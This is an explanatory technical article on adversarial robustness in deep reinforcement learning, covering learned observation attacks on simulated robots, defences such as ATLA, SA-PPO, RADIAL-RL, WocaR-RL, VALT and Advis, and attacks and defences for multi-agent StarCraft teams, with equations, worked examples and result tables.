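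1. The environment is in state s. The network draws a vector Δ that contains one proposed shift for each reading.
2. The program adds the shifts to the true readings and projects the result into the budget, ŝ = Proj(s + Δ).
3. The agent receives ŝ and draws an action a from π(a | ŝ).
4. The environment returns the reward r and the next state s′.
5. The program stores (s, Δ, −r, s′) as one experience of the adversary.
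6. After a batch of such steps, PPO updates φ, and the process begins again with the agent unchanged.

For an l-infinity budget, the projection clips each reading to the permitted range. Suppose the Hopper's torso angle has a normalised value of −0.10, the budget is 0.075, and the network proposes a shift of 0.20. The sum is 0.10, but the agent receives −0.025, the highest value the budget permits. Clipping keeps every reading within the budget, so the neural version does not need the penalty C.

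The attack needs no gradients from the agent's network, but it does need the true state, the reward and a great many trial episodes against the same policy. Zhang and colleagues called it the "optimal" attack, with quotation marks because a neural network trained by PPO only approximates the optimum in the lemma. A later paper, *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), calls it SA-RL.

In the HalfCheetah runs that Zhang and colleagues illustrate, an undefended robot scored 7,094 without attack. The strongest attack from their 2020 work reduced this to 85, and the robot practically stopped. The learned attack reduced it to −743 by making the robot run backwards. Making it run backwards for a whole episode takes a coordinated series of false readings. The older attack doesn't plan ahead in this way because it uses a critic that predicts the agent's return if nobody disturbs it after the current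 step.

### With the adversary fixed, memory helps

The agent's turn is harder. Hold the adversary fixed, and the agent receives a false reading ŝ with probability ν(ŝ | s) whenever the true state is s. A second lemma, from the 2021 paper, identifies this as a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the model for noisy sensors. Here the adversary supplies the probability O of each observation:

$$O(\hat{s} \mid s) = \nu(\hat{s} \mid s)$$

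The proof consists of this substitution, because the agent cannot tell an adversary that follows fixed rules from a faulty sensor that produces the same errors.

In a POMDP, the best policy usually depends on the history of observations and actions. In the gridworld, an agent without memory has to rely on the adversary's report of its position. But if every move succeeds, an agent that remembers its starting cell can work out its position by counting its own moves, whatever the adversary reports.

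Zhang and colleagues used SARSOP, a program that solves small POMDPs, to find a controller for the gridworld with its worst adversary. The controller had eight memory states and earned close to the full reward despite the adversary. But this adversary had learned to exploit the old policy, and Zhang and colleagues do not report training a new adversary against the controller.

Exact solvers cannot handle a simulated robot. For the MuJoCo tasks, Zhang and colleagues replaced the usual policy network with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries a set of internal numbers from each step to the next. It can compare the latest readings with earlier ones and with the torques it has applied. The policy is now π(a | h_t), where the history h_t contains every falsified observation and every action so far:

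$$h_t = (\hat{s}_0, a_0, \hat{s}_1, a_1, \ldots, \hat{s}_t)$$

PPO keeps its usual form, with the history in place of the state. It maximises

$$J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t} \min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-c, 1+c)\, A_t\right), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

N is the number of episodes. The advantage A_t measures how much better an action turned out than the agent's value network predicted, and a second LSTM estimates it from the same history. The ratio ρ_t divides the action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. With c = 0.2, raising a good action's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value does not increase the objective further, which keeps each policy change small. Gradients are computed back through at most 100 time steps.

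### The training loop

ATLA alternates between training the agent and training the adversary, as RARL does. In the agent's turn, the adversary stays fixed and falsifies the agent's readings for a batch of steps. PPO then uses the false readings, the actions and the rewards to update the agent so that its return rises. In the adversary's turn, the agent stays fixed and PPO updates the adversary on a new batch, as in the attack above.

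The algorithm allows several updates per turn, but Zhang and colleagues made one update each to the agent and the adversary in every experiment and did not tune this number. The agent and the adversary each have their own policy network and value network.

In the agent's turn, its value network learns from the false readings, although the simulator could easily supply the true states. Zhang and colleagues found that training the agent's policy and advantage estimates on the true states led to worse results. They attribute this to a mismatch with the theory, in which the agent has access only to its observations.

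Learning under attack is also slower. For Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, ATLA trained for 5 million steps and plain PPO for 2 million. Some agents needed a larger *entropy bonus*, a reward for keeping their actions varied, because an agent under constant attack may otherwise stop exploring too early. Zhang and colleagues note that longer training did not help plain PPO against strong attacks, but they do not report whether it would help the strongest method they compared ATLA with.

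The ATLA paper does not prove that the alternation reaches the max-min solution, and as in RARL, training could in principle cycle without converging. The paper reports that training converged reliably on all four robots, but its results for agents part-way through training are mixed. Under one fixed type of attack, the Hopper agent's return was 716 after a fifth of its training, 3,181 after four fifths and 2,244 at the end. On Ant, the return rose from 216 to 4,136 without a drop.

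The last component is a *smoothness regulariser*, a penalty on how much the policy's output can change within the budget. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2020, and PPO with this penalty but no adversary is called SA-PPO. The regulariser directly penalises the fragility that the learned adversary exposes. For the LSTM version, the program estimates the largest change with two noisy gradient steps per reading, since the more exact method takes a lot of computation for networks with memory.

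On the Hopper, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a heavier penalty could replace the adversary, but no weight they tried, up to 1, matched ATLA's return under attack. At the highest weight, the robot's return was only 1,436 even without an attack.

### Six attacks and 21 agents

Zhang and colleagues tried six types of attack on each defended agent:

- The random attack adds uniform noise within the budget.
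- The critic attack follows the gradient of the agent's own critic, as in the work of Pattanaik and colleagues.
- The maximal action difference attack looks for the reading that changes the policy's action most.
- The robust Sarsa attack trains a new critic on the finished policy, with an extra penalty that keeps its estimates steady under small changes to the action, and follows that critic's gradient.
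- The snooping attack trains an imitation of the policy by watching it act, computes disturbances for the imitation and applies them to the real agent.
- The learned attack trains an adversary network with PPO against the finished agent, which makes it adaptive.

Zhang and colleagues ran the robust Sarsa attack with 30 settings. They ran the learned attack with 100 to 200 because PPO is sensitive to hyperparameters such as the learning rate. The page for their code, *ATLA robust RL*, includes a script for Ant that trains 216 adversaries against a single agent. For each agent, they averaged the return over 50 episodes under each adversary and reported the lowest average.

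Agents trained with the same program can vary widely in quality, so Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents with each method and reported the one with median robustness. According to the paper's appendix, they ranked the 21 under four attacks (random, critic, maximal action difference and robust Sarsa) and ran the learned attack only on the median agent. The ranking might have been different under the learned attack, which was usually the strongest.

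### The attacked returns

The table gives each method's lowest return under attack, with its standard deviation. The attack budgets were 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for Ant and HalfCheetah.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 636 ± 9 | 1,086 ± 516 | −872 ± 436 | −660 ± 218 |
| PPO trained on critic attacks | 291 ± 7 | 733 ± 1,012 | −672 ± 100 | 447 ± 192 |
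| PPO with LSTM | 784 ± 48 | 1,259 ± 937 | −513 ± 104 | −886 ± 30 |
| SA-PPO | 1,076 ± 791 | 2,908 ± 1,136 | 2,511 ± 1,117 | 3,028 ± 23 |
| ATLA without memory | 976 ± 40 | 2,213 ± 915 | 33 ± 327 | 2,170 ± 2,097 |
| ATLA with LSTM | 1,224 ± 191 | 3,219 ± 1,132 | 716 ± 256 | 2,485 ± 1,488 |
| ATLA with LSTM and regulariser | 1,772 ± 802 | 3,239 ± 894 | 3,765 ± 101 | 4,806 ± 603 |

The full method has the highest return under attack on all four robots, but with no attack it earns less than plain PPO on three of them. Its lead over SA-PPO is large on HalfCheetah and Ant. On Walker2d the lead is 331 points, with a standard error of about 200 based on 50 episodes per agent, so chance could explain it. The standard deviations measure variation between episodes of one agent, so they don't show how the other 20 agents would have scored.

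The early approach of training on critic attacks failed even when the robot learned to move, because the agent became robust to that one weak attack and little else. In the table row for this approach, the HalfCheetah agent earned a return of 5,440 under the critic attack and 447 under the learned attack. On Hopper, the returns were 2,681 and 291.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* raises the possibility that ATLA agents might have the same problem with a stronger training adversary. It also notes that training the adversary can be the slowest part of ATLA, and reports that agents trained against a different learned attack, PA-AD, are more robust overall than ATLA's. The 2021 Walker2d results hint at this problem, because the full ATLA agent and SA-PPO were weakest against different attacks. Under the learned attack, ATLA earned 3,663 and SA-PPO earned 2,908. Under the robust Sarsa attack, ATLA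 earned 3,239 and SA-PPO earned 3,808.

Robust Sarsa was also the most damaging attack on the full ATLA agent for HalfCheetah, reducing its reward to 4,806, compared with 5,058 under the learned attack. An optimal attack would do at least as much damage as any other with the same budget, so PPO had not found the worst adversary even after a hundred or more attempts. The code page lists 5,058 for HalfCheetah and 3,663 for Walker2d under "strongest attack", although the paper includes lower figures for both.

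### What each component adds

Memory alone does little for robustness: adding an LSTM to plain PPO raised its return under attack by 148 points on Hopper but lowered it by 226 on HalfCheetah. Without an adversary in training, the agent is not rewarded for checking its latest readings against earlier ones. When the agent is trained against ATLA's adversary, the LSTM raises return under attack on every robot, by amounts ranging from 248 points on Hopper to 1,006 on Walker2d.

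ATLA without memory, which uses the learned adversary alone, helps a lot on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. On Ant it only raises the return from −872 to 33, so the robot no longer walks the wrong way but achieves almost nothing. Ant has by far the most readings of the four robots, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network's fragility matters more in tasks with many readings. The regulariser's effect fits this explanation, since adding it to ATLA with LSTM gains 3,049 points on Ant and only 20 on Walker2d. But the number of readings doesn't fully explain the effect, because HalfCheetah has as few as Walker2d and gains 2,321. HalfCheetah's budget was three times as large as Walker2d's, which may account for part of the difference.

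Zhang and colleagues did not test an LSTM with the regulariser and no adversary. Their results therefore don't show how much of the full method's 1,254-point lead over SA-PPO on Ant comes from the learned adversary and how much from the LSTM's memory.

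## Can robustness be trained without training an attacker?

ATLA's adversary needs its own episodes against each new version of the agent, which roughly doubles the experience needed for training. Other methods avoid these extra episodes by calculating from the policy network how far a false reading within the budget could shift the agent's action. Some also estimate how much reward the shifted actions would lose over the rest of the episode.

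### Penalising changes in the output

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proved that the harm an attack on observations can do depends on how much it changes the policy's output:

$$\max_{s}\left[V(s) - \tilde{V}(s)\right] \le \alpha \max_{s}\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} D_{\text{TV}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\right), \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|R|$$

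V is the value without attack, and Ṽ is the value under the worst adversary. The total variation distance D_TV compares the policy's action probabilities for the true reading s and the false reading ŝ. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. If no permitted reading changes the probabilities, no attack can lower the value.

The bound is too loose to predict returns. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward. An agent whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 cannot lose more than 100 in return, so the bound is informative only if D_TV stays below about 0.005 in every state. The bound is still useful for training because it identifies D_TV as a quantity to reduce.

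SA-PPO adds a penalty on this quantity to PPO's ordinary loss. A robot's policy usually draws each torque i from a normal distribution. The network supplies the mean μ_i, and the standard deviation σ_i is the same in every state. Total variation is hard to compute, so Zhang and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, which limits it from above. For these policies the penalty is

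$$L_{\text{SA-PPO}} = \sum_{s}\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{\left(\mu_i(\hat{s})-\mu_i(s)\right)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

If the worst false reading shifts one mean torque from 0.6 to 0.8 and σ is 0.2, the penalty is ½ × (0.2 / 0.2)² = 0.5. Training multiplies the penalty by a weight κ, which sets how much smoothness counts relative to reward.

A deep Q-learning agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so a change in the values matters only if another action overtakes the preferred one. SA-DQN therefore penalises the lead that any rival action can gain:

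$$L_{\text{SA-DQN}} = \sum_s \max\left\{\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}\ \max_{a\neq a^*(s)}\left[Q(\hat{s},a) - Q(\hat{s},a^*(s))\right],\ -c\right\}$$

Here a*(s) is the preferred action for the true image, and c is a small positive margin. Once the preferred action leads by at least c under every permitted disturbance, the penalty stops changing, and the network is then trained only to play the game well.

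### Searching for the worst reading

Both penalties contain a maximum over all permitted readings, and a program has to estimate it for every state in a training batch. One way is to climb the gradient. If 𝓡(ŝ) is the size of the change in the output, a search with K steps repeats

$$\hat{s}_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{B(s)}\left(\hat{s}_k + \eta\nabla\mathcal{R}(\hat{s}_k) + \sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\,\zeta\right), \qquad \eta = \epsilon/K$$

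ζ is random noise and β controls its strength. The search starts at the true reading, where the change in output is zero and so is its gradient, so without noise it would never move. It may also miss the worst reading, in which case the penalty is too small.

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reports an error in the original code for this search. Training gradually raises the budget from zero. While the budget is small, the error makes the noisy steps so small that the search can stall at its starting point. Later codebases built on the original inherited the error.

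The other way is *convex relaxation*, which calculates limits on the network's output that hold for every permitted reading. These limits may be too wide, which would make the penalty too large. Andam and colleagues compared the two during training and found that ten steps of the noisy search gave far lower estimates than the relaxation. The true maximum lies between the two, so we can't tell from the gap alone how much comes from a weak search and how much from a loose bound.

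### An interval bound worked through

The simplest relaxation is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a lowest and a highest value through the network one layer at a time. To get the lowest value of a weighted sum, it uses the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. It does the reverse to get the highest value.

Take an invented network with two readings, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, and a budget of 0.1. It has two hidden units and outputs one torque y:

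$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1+x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x_1-x_2), \qquad y = h_1-h_2$$

| Quantity | Value at the true readings | Lowest by IBP | Highest by IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| x₂ | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| h₁ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| h₂ | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| y | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

IBP guarantees that no permitted attack pushes the torque outside the range from 0.2 to 1.0, but the actual range is narrower. Neither sum falls below zero, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which runs only from 0.4 to 0.8. A torque of 0.2 would require x₁ to be 0.4 in the first unit and 0.6 in the second. IBP allows this impossible combination because it bounds the two units separately.

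With σ = 0.2, the largest shift of 0.2 gives an SA-PPO penalty of 0.5, but IBP's bound of 0.4 gives 2. In a deeper network, the excess can grow at each layer. Tighter relaxations such as CROWN carry formulas in x₁ and x₂ through the network instead of numbers. Here x₁ cancels and the range is exact, but the method takes more computation.

Training can also tighten the bound. A network with h₁ = h₂ = max(0, x₂) and y = h₁ + h₂ produces the same torques for these readings, and IBP gives their exact range, 0.4 to 0.8. A penalty based on IBP therefore favours networks that IBP can analyse accurately. It may also steer training away from useful policies whose bounds are loose.

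### RADIAL-RL: bounds inside the loss

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2021), used IBP to build a second loss for the agent. Their method, RADIAL-RL, minimises a mixture of the two:

$$L_{\text{RADIAL}} = \kappa L_{\text{nom}} + (1-\kappa)L_{\text{adv}}$$

L_nom is the ordinary loss of the learning algorithm, and κ = 1 gives ordinary training. For deep Q-learning, L_adv penalises overlap between the Q-value ranges of the chosen action a and every other action y:

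$$L_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_y D(y)\,\max\left(0,\ \overline{Q}(s,y) - \underline{Q}(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(y)\right)\right], \qquad D(y) = \max\left(0, Q(s,a)-Q(s,y)\right)$$

The bars mark the upper and lower bounds. Suppose the chosen action has a Q-value of 10 and a lower bound of 8. A second action, with a Q-value of 6 and an upper bound of 9, could overtake it. The second action's Q-value is 4 lower, so its penalty is 4 × (9 − 8 + 2) = 12. A third action, with a Q-value of 9.8 and an upper bound of 11.8, overlaps more with the chosen action, but its Q-value is only 0.2 lower, so its penalty is 0.2 × (11.8 − 8 + 0.1) = 0.78. SA-DQN does not weight its penalty by this difference in Q-value.

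For PPO, RADIAL-RL changes the probability ratio in the usual loss. The loss uses the lowest probability that the policy could give an action under attack if the action turned out better than expected, and the highest if it turned out worse. In the two-unit network, suppose the robot tried a torque of 0.7 and it worked well. Within the IBP range, the mean that makes 0.7 least likely is 0.2. At that mean, with σ = 0.2, the policy would be only about 5 per cent as likely to choose a torque near 0.7 as it is without attack. Training raises this worst-case probability by moving the mean or narrowing the range.

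Oikarinen and colleagues tested RADIAL-RL on four Atari games, on MuJoCo robots and on ProcGen, a set of games with computer-generated levels. They reported that it resisted disturbances up to five times as strong as SA-DQN, SA-PPO and an earlier Atari method could withstand, and that training took 2 to 10 times less computation than the methods of Zhang and colleagues.

In their 2026 tests, Andam and colleagues did not find that saving on HalfCheetah, where RADIAL took about 10 per cent longer to train than SA-PPO. RADIAL's lowest return under attack was higher than SA-PPO's on HalfCheetah (4,028 against 3,796) but lower on Hopper (859 against 1,129). They used the loss described in the RADIAL paper, which differs from the one in the original code.

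### WocaR-RL: damage over the rest of the episode

A penalty on one step's output doesn't account for where a changed action leads. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an agent that can walk home by two routes, one of them close to a bomb. Without an attack, both routes work. If the agent takes the route near the bomb, a smooth policy limits an attack to slight changes in its steps, but even a slight change there can kill the agent. Smoothing the network doesn't fix this because the problem is the choice of route.

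The policy in the ATLA paper's gridworld is a table, so a penalty on output changes could only push it towards the same action in neighbouring cells. An agent that took the same action everywhere, such as moving north, might never reach its target.

Liang and colleagues' method, worst-case-aware robust RL (WocaR-RL), trains a second critic to predict the return if the worst attack strikes at every future step:

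$$Q_{\text{wc}}(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\min_{a'\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s')} Q_{\text{wc}}(s',a')\right]$$

𝒜_adv(s′) is the set of actions that some permitted false reading could make the policy choose in s′. This resembles Nie and colleagues' critic for altered actions, except that their adversary can add any disturbance within its budget to the action, while this one can only cause actions that the policy itself would output. The update can reuse recorded experience, so it needs no extra episodes.

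Suppose the route past the bomb is worth 100 without attack and the other route 90, but an attack beside the bomb reduces the first to −50. An ordinary critic favours the route past the bomb. The worst-case critic passes the −50 back from step to step until the agent takes it into account at the fork. WocaR-RL trains the policy on both critics, and it also includes a smoothness penalty with the weight

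$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q_{\text{wc}}(s,a)$$

The weight is large where a wrong action would be disastrous, such as beside the bomb, and small where little depends on the action.

Liang and colleagues proved that repeating the update with the exact set 𝒜_adv converges to the true worst-case value. In practice they use output bounds, which can include actions that no attack could cause, so the result is a lower bound on that value. For the two-unit network, suppose the critic predicts 100 at the intended torque of 0.6, 90 at 0.4 and 60 at 0.2. The worst torque an attack can cause is 0.4, so with a reward of 2 and γ = 0.99, the exact worst-case target is 2 + 0.99 × 90 = 91.1. IBP also includes 0.2, which no attack can produce, and this lowers the target to 2 + 0.99 × 60 = 61.4. The next update starts from this pessimistic value, and the error builds up over many steps. An agent might then avoid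 a good route because the bound overstates its danger.

On Walker2d, Liang and colleagues reported that their agent trained with about half the samples and half the running time of PA-ATLA, the version of ATLA that trains against PA-AD, and got 20 per cent more return under the strongest attack. Their agent lowered its body to stay stable, while the PA-ATLA agent hopped on one leg, which may be a sign that it had overfitted to its own adversary.

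Later results were mixed. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues retested the method with PPO in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025). On Walker2d, its lowest return under attack was 3,791, compared with 2,359 for ATLA. On Ant, it was −637, below even plain PPO's −404. Andam and colleagues found two possible reasons in the published code. The code computes the bounds for a budget of 0.01 on every robot, although the usual attacks have budgets of 0.05 to 0.15, and it leaves out the weights w(s).

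### One critic for the agent and the adversary

PPO discards its experience after each round of updates. An *off-policy* algorithm such as SAC stores experience and learns from it many times, so it needs fewer simulator steps. ATLA is poorly suited to off-policy algorithms because its adversary has to train against a fixed agent, and a SAC agent changes after almost every step.

Nakanishi and colleagues avoid the practice episodes by using a symmetry between the two sides. Since the adversary's reward is the agent's reward negated, the adversary's value for showing ŝ in the true state s follows from the agent's Q-function:

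$$Q_{\text{adversary}}(s,\hat{s}) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})}\left[Q_{\text{agent}}(s,a)\right]$$

This requires a Q_agent that accounts for future attacks, which the critic used in the early gradient attacks did not. Q_agent's training target is therefore computed as if the adversary also falsifies the next reading. Nakanishi and colleagues proved that, for a fixed agent, the agent's and adversary's values then converge to the same numbers with opposite signs, so the adversary doesn't need a separate critic.

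Their framework, virtual alternative training (VALT), also softens the adversary. It adds a cost for departing from random noise p within the budget, and with one choice of cost the best adversary has an exact formula:

$$\nu(\hat{s} \mid s) = \frac{p(\hat{s} \mid s)\,\exp\left(-V(s,\hat{s})/\alpha\right)}{Z}$$

V(s, ŝ) is the value the agent can expect in state s after seeing ŝ, α sets how soft the adversary's choice is, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two readings give the agent values of 100 and 92, and α = 4, the adversary shows the more harmful one 88 per cent of the time.

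VALT-SOFT trains a small attacker network to imitate this formula, using recorded states and the agent's critic, without extra episodes. VALT-EPS mixes random readings with the worst reading that two gradient steps can find, so it needs no attacker network. The share of worst readings rises from 0 to 1 during training. Both versions then improve the policy on the falsified readings. On all robots except Walker2d, they also use SA-PPO's smoothness penalty.

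Nakanishi and colleagues trained eight agents with each method, chose the median one and tested it against eight attacks, some calculated and some learned. The table gives its average return under the most damaging attack. The versions of SA-PPO and ATLA tested have memory. "SAC with learned adversary" alternates between training a SAC agent and training a PPO adversary.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | Simulator steps in millions, in the same order |
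|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | −128 | 871 | 540 | −404 | 5 / 5 / 5 / 10 |
| SA-PPO | 2,839 | 1,528 | 281 | 3,196 | 5 / 5 / 5 / 10 |
| ATLA | 3,504 | 1,806 | 2,359 | 2,408 | 10 / 10 / 10 / 20 |
| WocaR-RL with PPO | 1,566 | 1,575 | 3,791 | −637 | 2 / 2 / 2 / 10 |
| Plain SAC | −51 | 2,979 | 337 | −1,953 | 1 / 0.5 / 1.5 / 3 |
| SAC with smoothness penalty | 2,026 | 2,947 | 5,180 | 68 | 1 / 0.5 / 1.5 / 3 |
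| SAC with learned adversary | 1,823 | 3,198 | 1,343 | −354 | 6 / 5.5 / 6.5 / 13 |
| VALT-EPS | 4,647 | 3,212 | 3,442 | 1,487 | 1 / 0.5 / 1.5 / 3 |
| VALT-SOFT | 3,584 | 2,986 | 4,981 | 2,757 | 1 / 0.5 / 1.5 / 3 |

VALT-SOFT beats ATLA on all four robots using about a twentieth to a seventh of ATLA's simulator steps, but part of this advantage comes from SAC. On Hopper, undefended SAC scores 2,979, and VALT-EPS adds only 233 points. The smoothness penalty alone does best on Walker2d. SA-PPO does best on Ant, although it uses more than three times as many steps as VALT. VALT's clearest gains over the other SAC agents are on HalfCheetah and Ant.

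On Ant, both VALT agents scored lowest under a simple gradient attack on their own critic. Because that critic predicts long-run damage, an attacker with access to it can find harmful readings without any training.

Nakanishi and colleagues also tried to combine WocaR-RL with SAC. The agents learned well at first, but their performance collapsed on all four robots as the training budget grew, even with bounds tighter than IBP's. Nakanishi and colleagues suspect that the policy was never trained on falsified readings while it was improving, so the worst-case critic became increasingly pessimistic without the policy learning how to respond.

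### Advis: reweighting ordinary episodes

Andam and colleagues' own method, adversarial importance sampling (Advis), estimates long-run damage without a second critic. Importance sampling uses episodes from one policy to estimate the return of another. It gives more weight to episodes that the other policy would produce more often. Here the other policy is the agent under attack, and the weight of an episode of T steps is

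$$\rho = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

π_old is the policy that recorded the episode, and π^wc is RADIAL's worst-case probability, which is low for good actions and high for bad ones. Suppose one recorded episode of two steps earned 10, with ratios of 0.5 and 0.8, and another earned 2, with ratios of 1.2 and 1.5. The weights are 0.4 and 1.8. The ordinary average return is 6, and the estimate under attack is (0.4 × 10 + 1.8 × 2) / 2 = 3.8.

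Advis adds a term based on this estimate to PPO's loss. The term can reward a high estimate, penalise the squared gap between the natural and estimated returns, or penalise the estimated return only when it falls below the natural one. None of the three options was best on every robot.

RADIAL treats each action on its own, but Advis multiplies the ratios across steps, so several slightly harmful changes in a row compound. The product becomes unstable over long episodes. A ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 steps gives a weight of about 21,000, and 0.99 gives about 0.00004. Andam and colleagues therefore compute the estimate over short stretches of an episode and normalise or cap the weights. They also raise the budget gradually during the first three quarters of training. The short stretches limit how far ahead the loss can measure damage, unless the weights carry over from one stretch to the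 next.

The estimate also inherits the weaknesses of the output bounds. The mean torque that makes a good action unlikely may be one that no false reading can produce. π^wc may also combine one false reading's effect on one action with another reading's effect on a different action, even though an adversary can show only one reading at a time. Advis can only reweight actions that the agent has tried, so the estimate can't include episodes in which an attack drives the robot somewhere it has never been.

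Andam and colleagues trained each method's agent for 2 million steps, using the same small network without memory and three seeds. They attacked each agent with 2,328 learned adversaries. They did not add SA-PPO's penalty to the other methods because they wanted to isolate each method's contribution, although the strongest published versions of ATLA and WocaR-RL include such a penalty. The table gives the lowest return over all attacks and the training time on HalfCheetah as a multiple of plain PPO's.

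| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3,796 | 1,129 | 401 | 1.9 |
| RADIAL | 4,028 | 859 | 543 | 2.0 |
| ATLA | 343 | 869 | 222 | 2.1 |
| PA-ATLA | 1,934 | 615 | 1,624 | 3.9 |
| WocaR-RL | −89 | 596 | 185 | 2.1 |
| Advis | 4,111 | 1,569 | 2,155 | 1.4 |

On each robot, Advis's lowest return is higher than any other method's, and Advis has the shortest training time. The time of 1.4 is for batches about the same size as the others'. With larger batches and five simulators in parallel, Advis finished in less time than plain PPO. On HalfCheetah, it leads RADIAL by only 83 points, and both have standard deviations above 500, so the two are about equal. On Walker2d, Advis beats SA-PPO under roughly the strongest 2 per cent of attacks, but SA-PPO has the higher average when weaker attacks are included. On Hopper, Advis had the lowest natural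 return of the six, at 2,600.

Advis kept its lead when Andam and colleagues replaced PPO with A3C, an older policy-learning algorithm, and used only the robust Sarsa attack. On Walker2d its lowest return was 2,170, against 1,726 for RADIAL and 714 for SA-PPO. On Hopper all three scored between 955 and 996.

Much of the protection disappeared when the attack exceeded the training budget. Under the robust Sarsa attack on Walker2d, the PPO version of Advis earned a return of 3,190 at the training budget of 0.05, 1,936 at 0.075 and 910 at 0.1. On Hopper, its return fell from 1,613 at a budget of 0.075 to 1,116 at 0.1, barely above SA-PPO's 1,079.

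## How does WALL train a team of agents?

ATLA, RADIAL-RL and the methods that followed them each protect a single agent. A team has a further weakness because its members depend on each other. In a StarCraft battle, a badly wounded soldier can step back and survive if a healthier one steps forward to take the enemy's fire. An attacker who controls the healthier soldier for a few moments can get the wounded one killed. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack based on this principle and a training method, WALL, that prepares teams for it. The attacker replaces the agents' actions but doesn't change their observations.

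### A joint value function for training

In the StarCraft tasks of SMAC, each agent sees only what is within a distance of 9 and can shoot at enemies within 6. At each step it moves in one of four directions, stops or attacks a particular enemy. Medical units heal instead of attacking. The team shares one reward, made up of the damage it does to enemy units, 10 points for each kill and 200 points for winning. This makes learning harder, because an idle agent gets the same reward as the agent that made the kill.

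The simulator has the complete state of the battle, but each agent observes only part of it. *Centralised training with decentralised execution* (CTDE) uses the complete state during training. A joint value function Q^tot(s, **a**) estimates the team's return from the complete state s and the list **a** of all the agents' actions. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations.

For this to work, the joint value has to break down into parts that the agents can use separately. Each agent i therefore has its own network, which estimates a value Q^i(τ^i, a^i) for each action a^i from the agent's own history τ^i. The simplest method, value decomposition networks (VDN), adds these values together:

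$$Q^{tot}(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q^i(\tau^i,a^i)$$

*QMIX* (2018) replaced the sum with a *mixing network*, which can combine the agents' values in more complicated ways and take the full state into account. Rashid (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explains the restriction that makes this safe. The weights in the mixing network cannot be negative, so the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises:

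$$\frac{\partial Q^{tot}}{\partial Q^i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

Suppose agent 1 values shooting at 5 and retreating at 3, while agent 2 values healing at 4 and shooting at 2. If the mixing network currently computes 2Q¹ + 0.5Q², the team's value is highest, at 12, when agent 1 shoots and agent 2 heals. Each agent finds its part of the best combination by picking the action it values most, and this works for any non-negative weights. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) notes that the mixing network is therefore unnecessary once training ends.

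A mixing network with non-negative weights cannot exactly represent the joint value function of a task in which each agent's best action depends on what the others do. For example, two soldiers might win if they both attack or both retreat, but lose if they do different things. QPLEX, a later method, can represent more kinds of joint value function and still lets each agent choose separately.

### Earlier defences for teams

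M3DDPG, the method of Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, trains each agent as if all the others, teammates included, were trying to lower its return. Each agent i has a critic that takes in everyone's actions, and its training target uses the worst actions the others could take next:

$$Q_i(s,a_1,\ldots,a_N) \leftarrow r_i + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\min_{a'_j,\ j\ne i} Q_i(s',a'_1,\ldots,a'_N)\right]$$

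Finding this minimum exactly takes too much computation when actions are continuous, so M3DDPG moves each of the other agents' actions one small step down the critic's gradient. If a teammate's action is 0.5, the critic's slope is 20 and the step size is 0.01, the target uses 0.5 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.3. Very small steps give the agent little protection, while large ones make the approximation inaccurate and may stop the agent from learning. Li and colleagues reported that their agents beat the baselines in four games that mix cooperation and competition. *ROMAX* (2021), which uses convex relaxation for the inner minimum, later found a task where M3DDPG did slightly worse than the same algorithm without the minimum. When the results from playing both sides were added up, M3DDPG scored −1.552, the ordinary algorithm −1.463 and ROMAX −0.805.

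ERNIE, from *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023), applies a smoothness regulariser to each agent k of the team:

$$R_\pi(o_k;\theta_k) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} D\left(\pi_{\theta_k}(o_k+\delta),\ \pi_{\theta_k}(o_k)\right)$$

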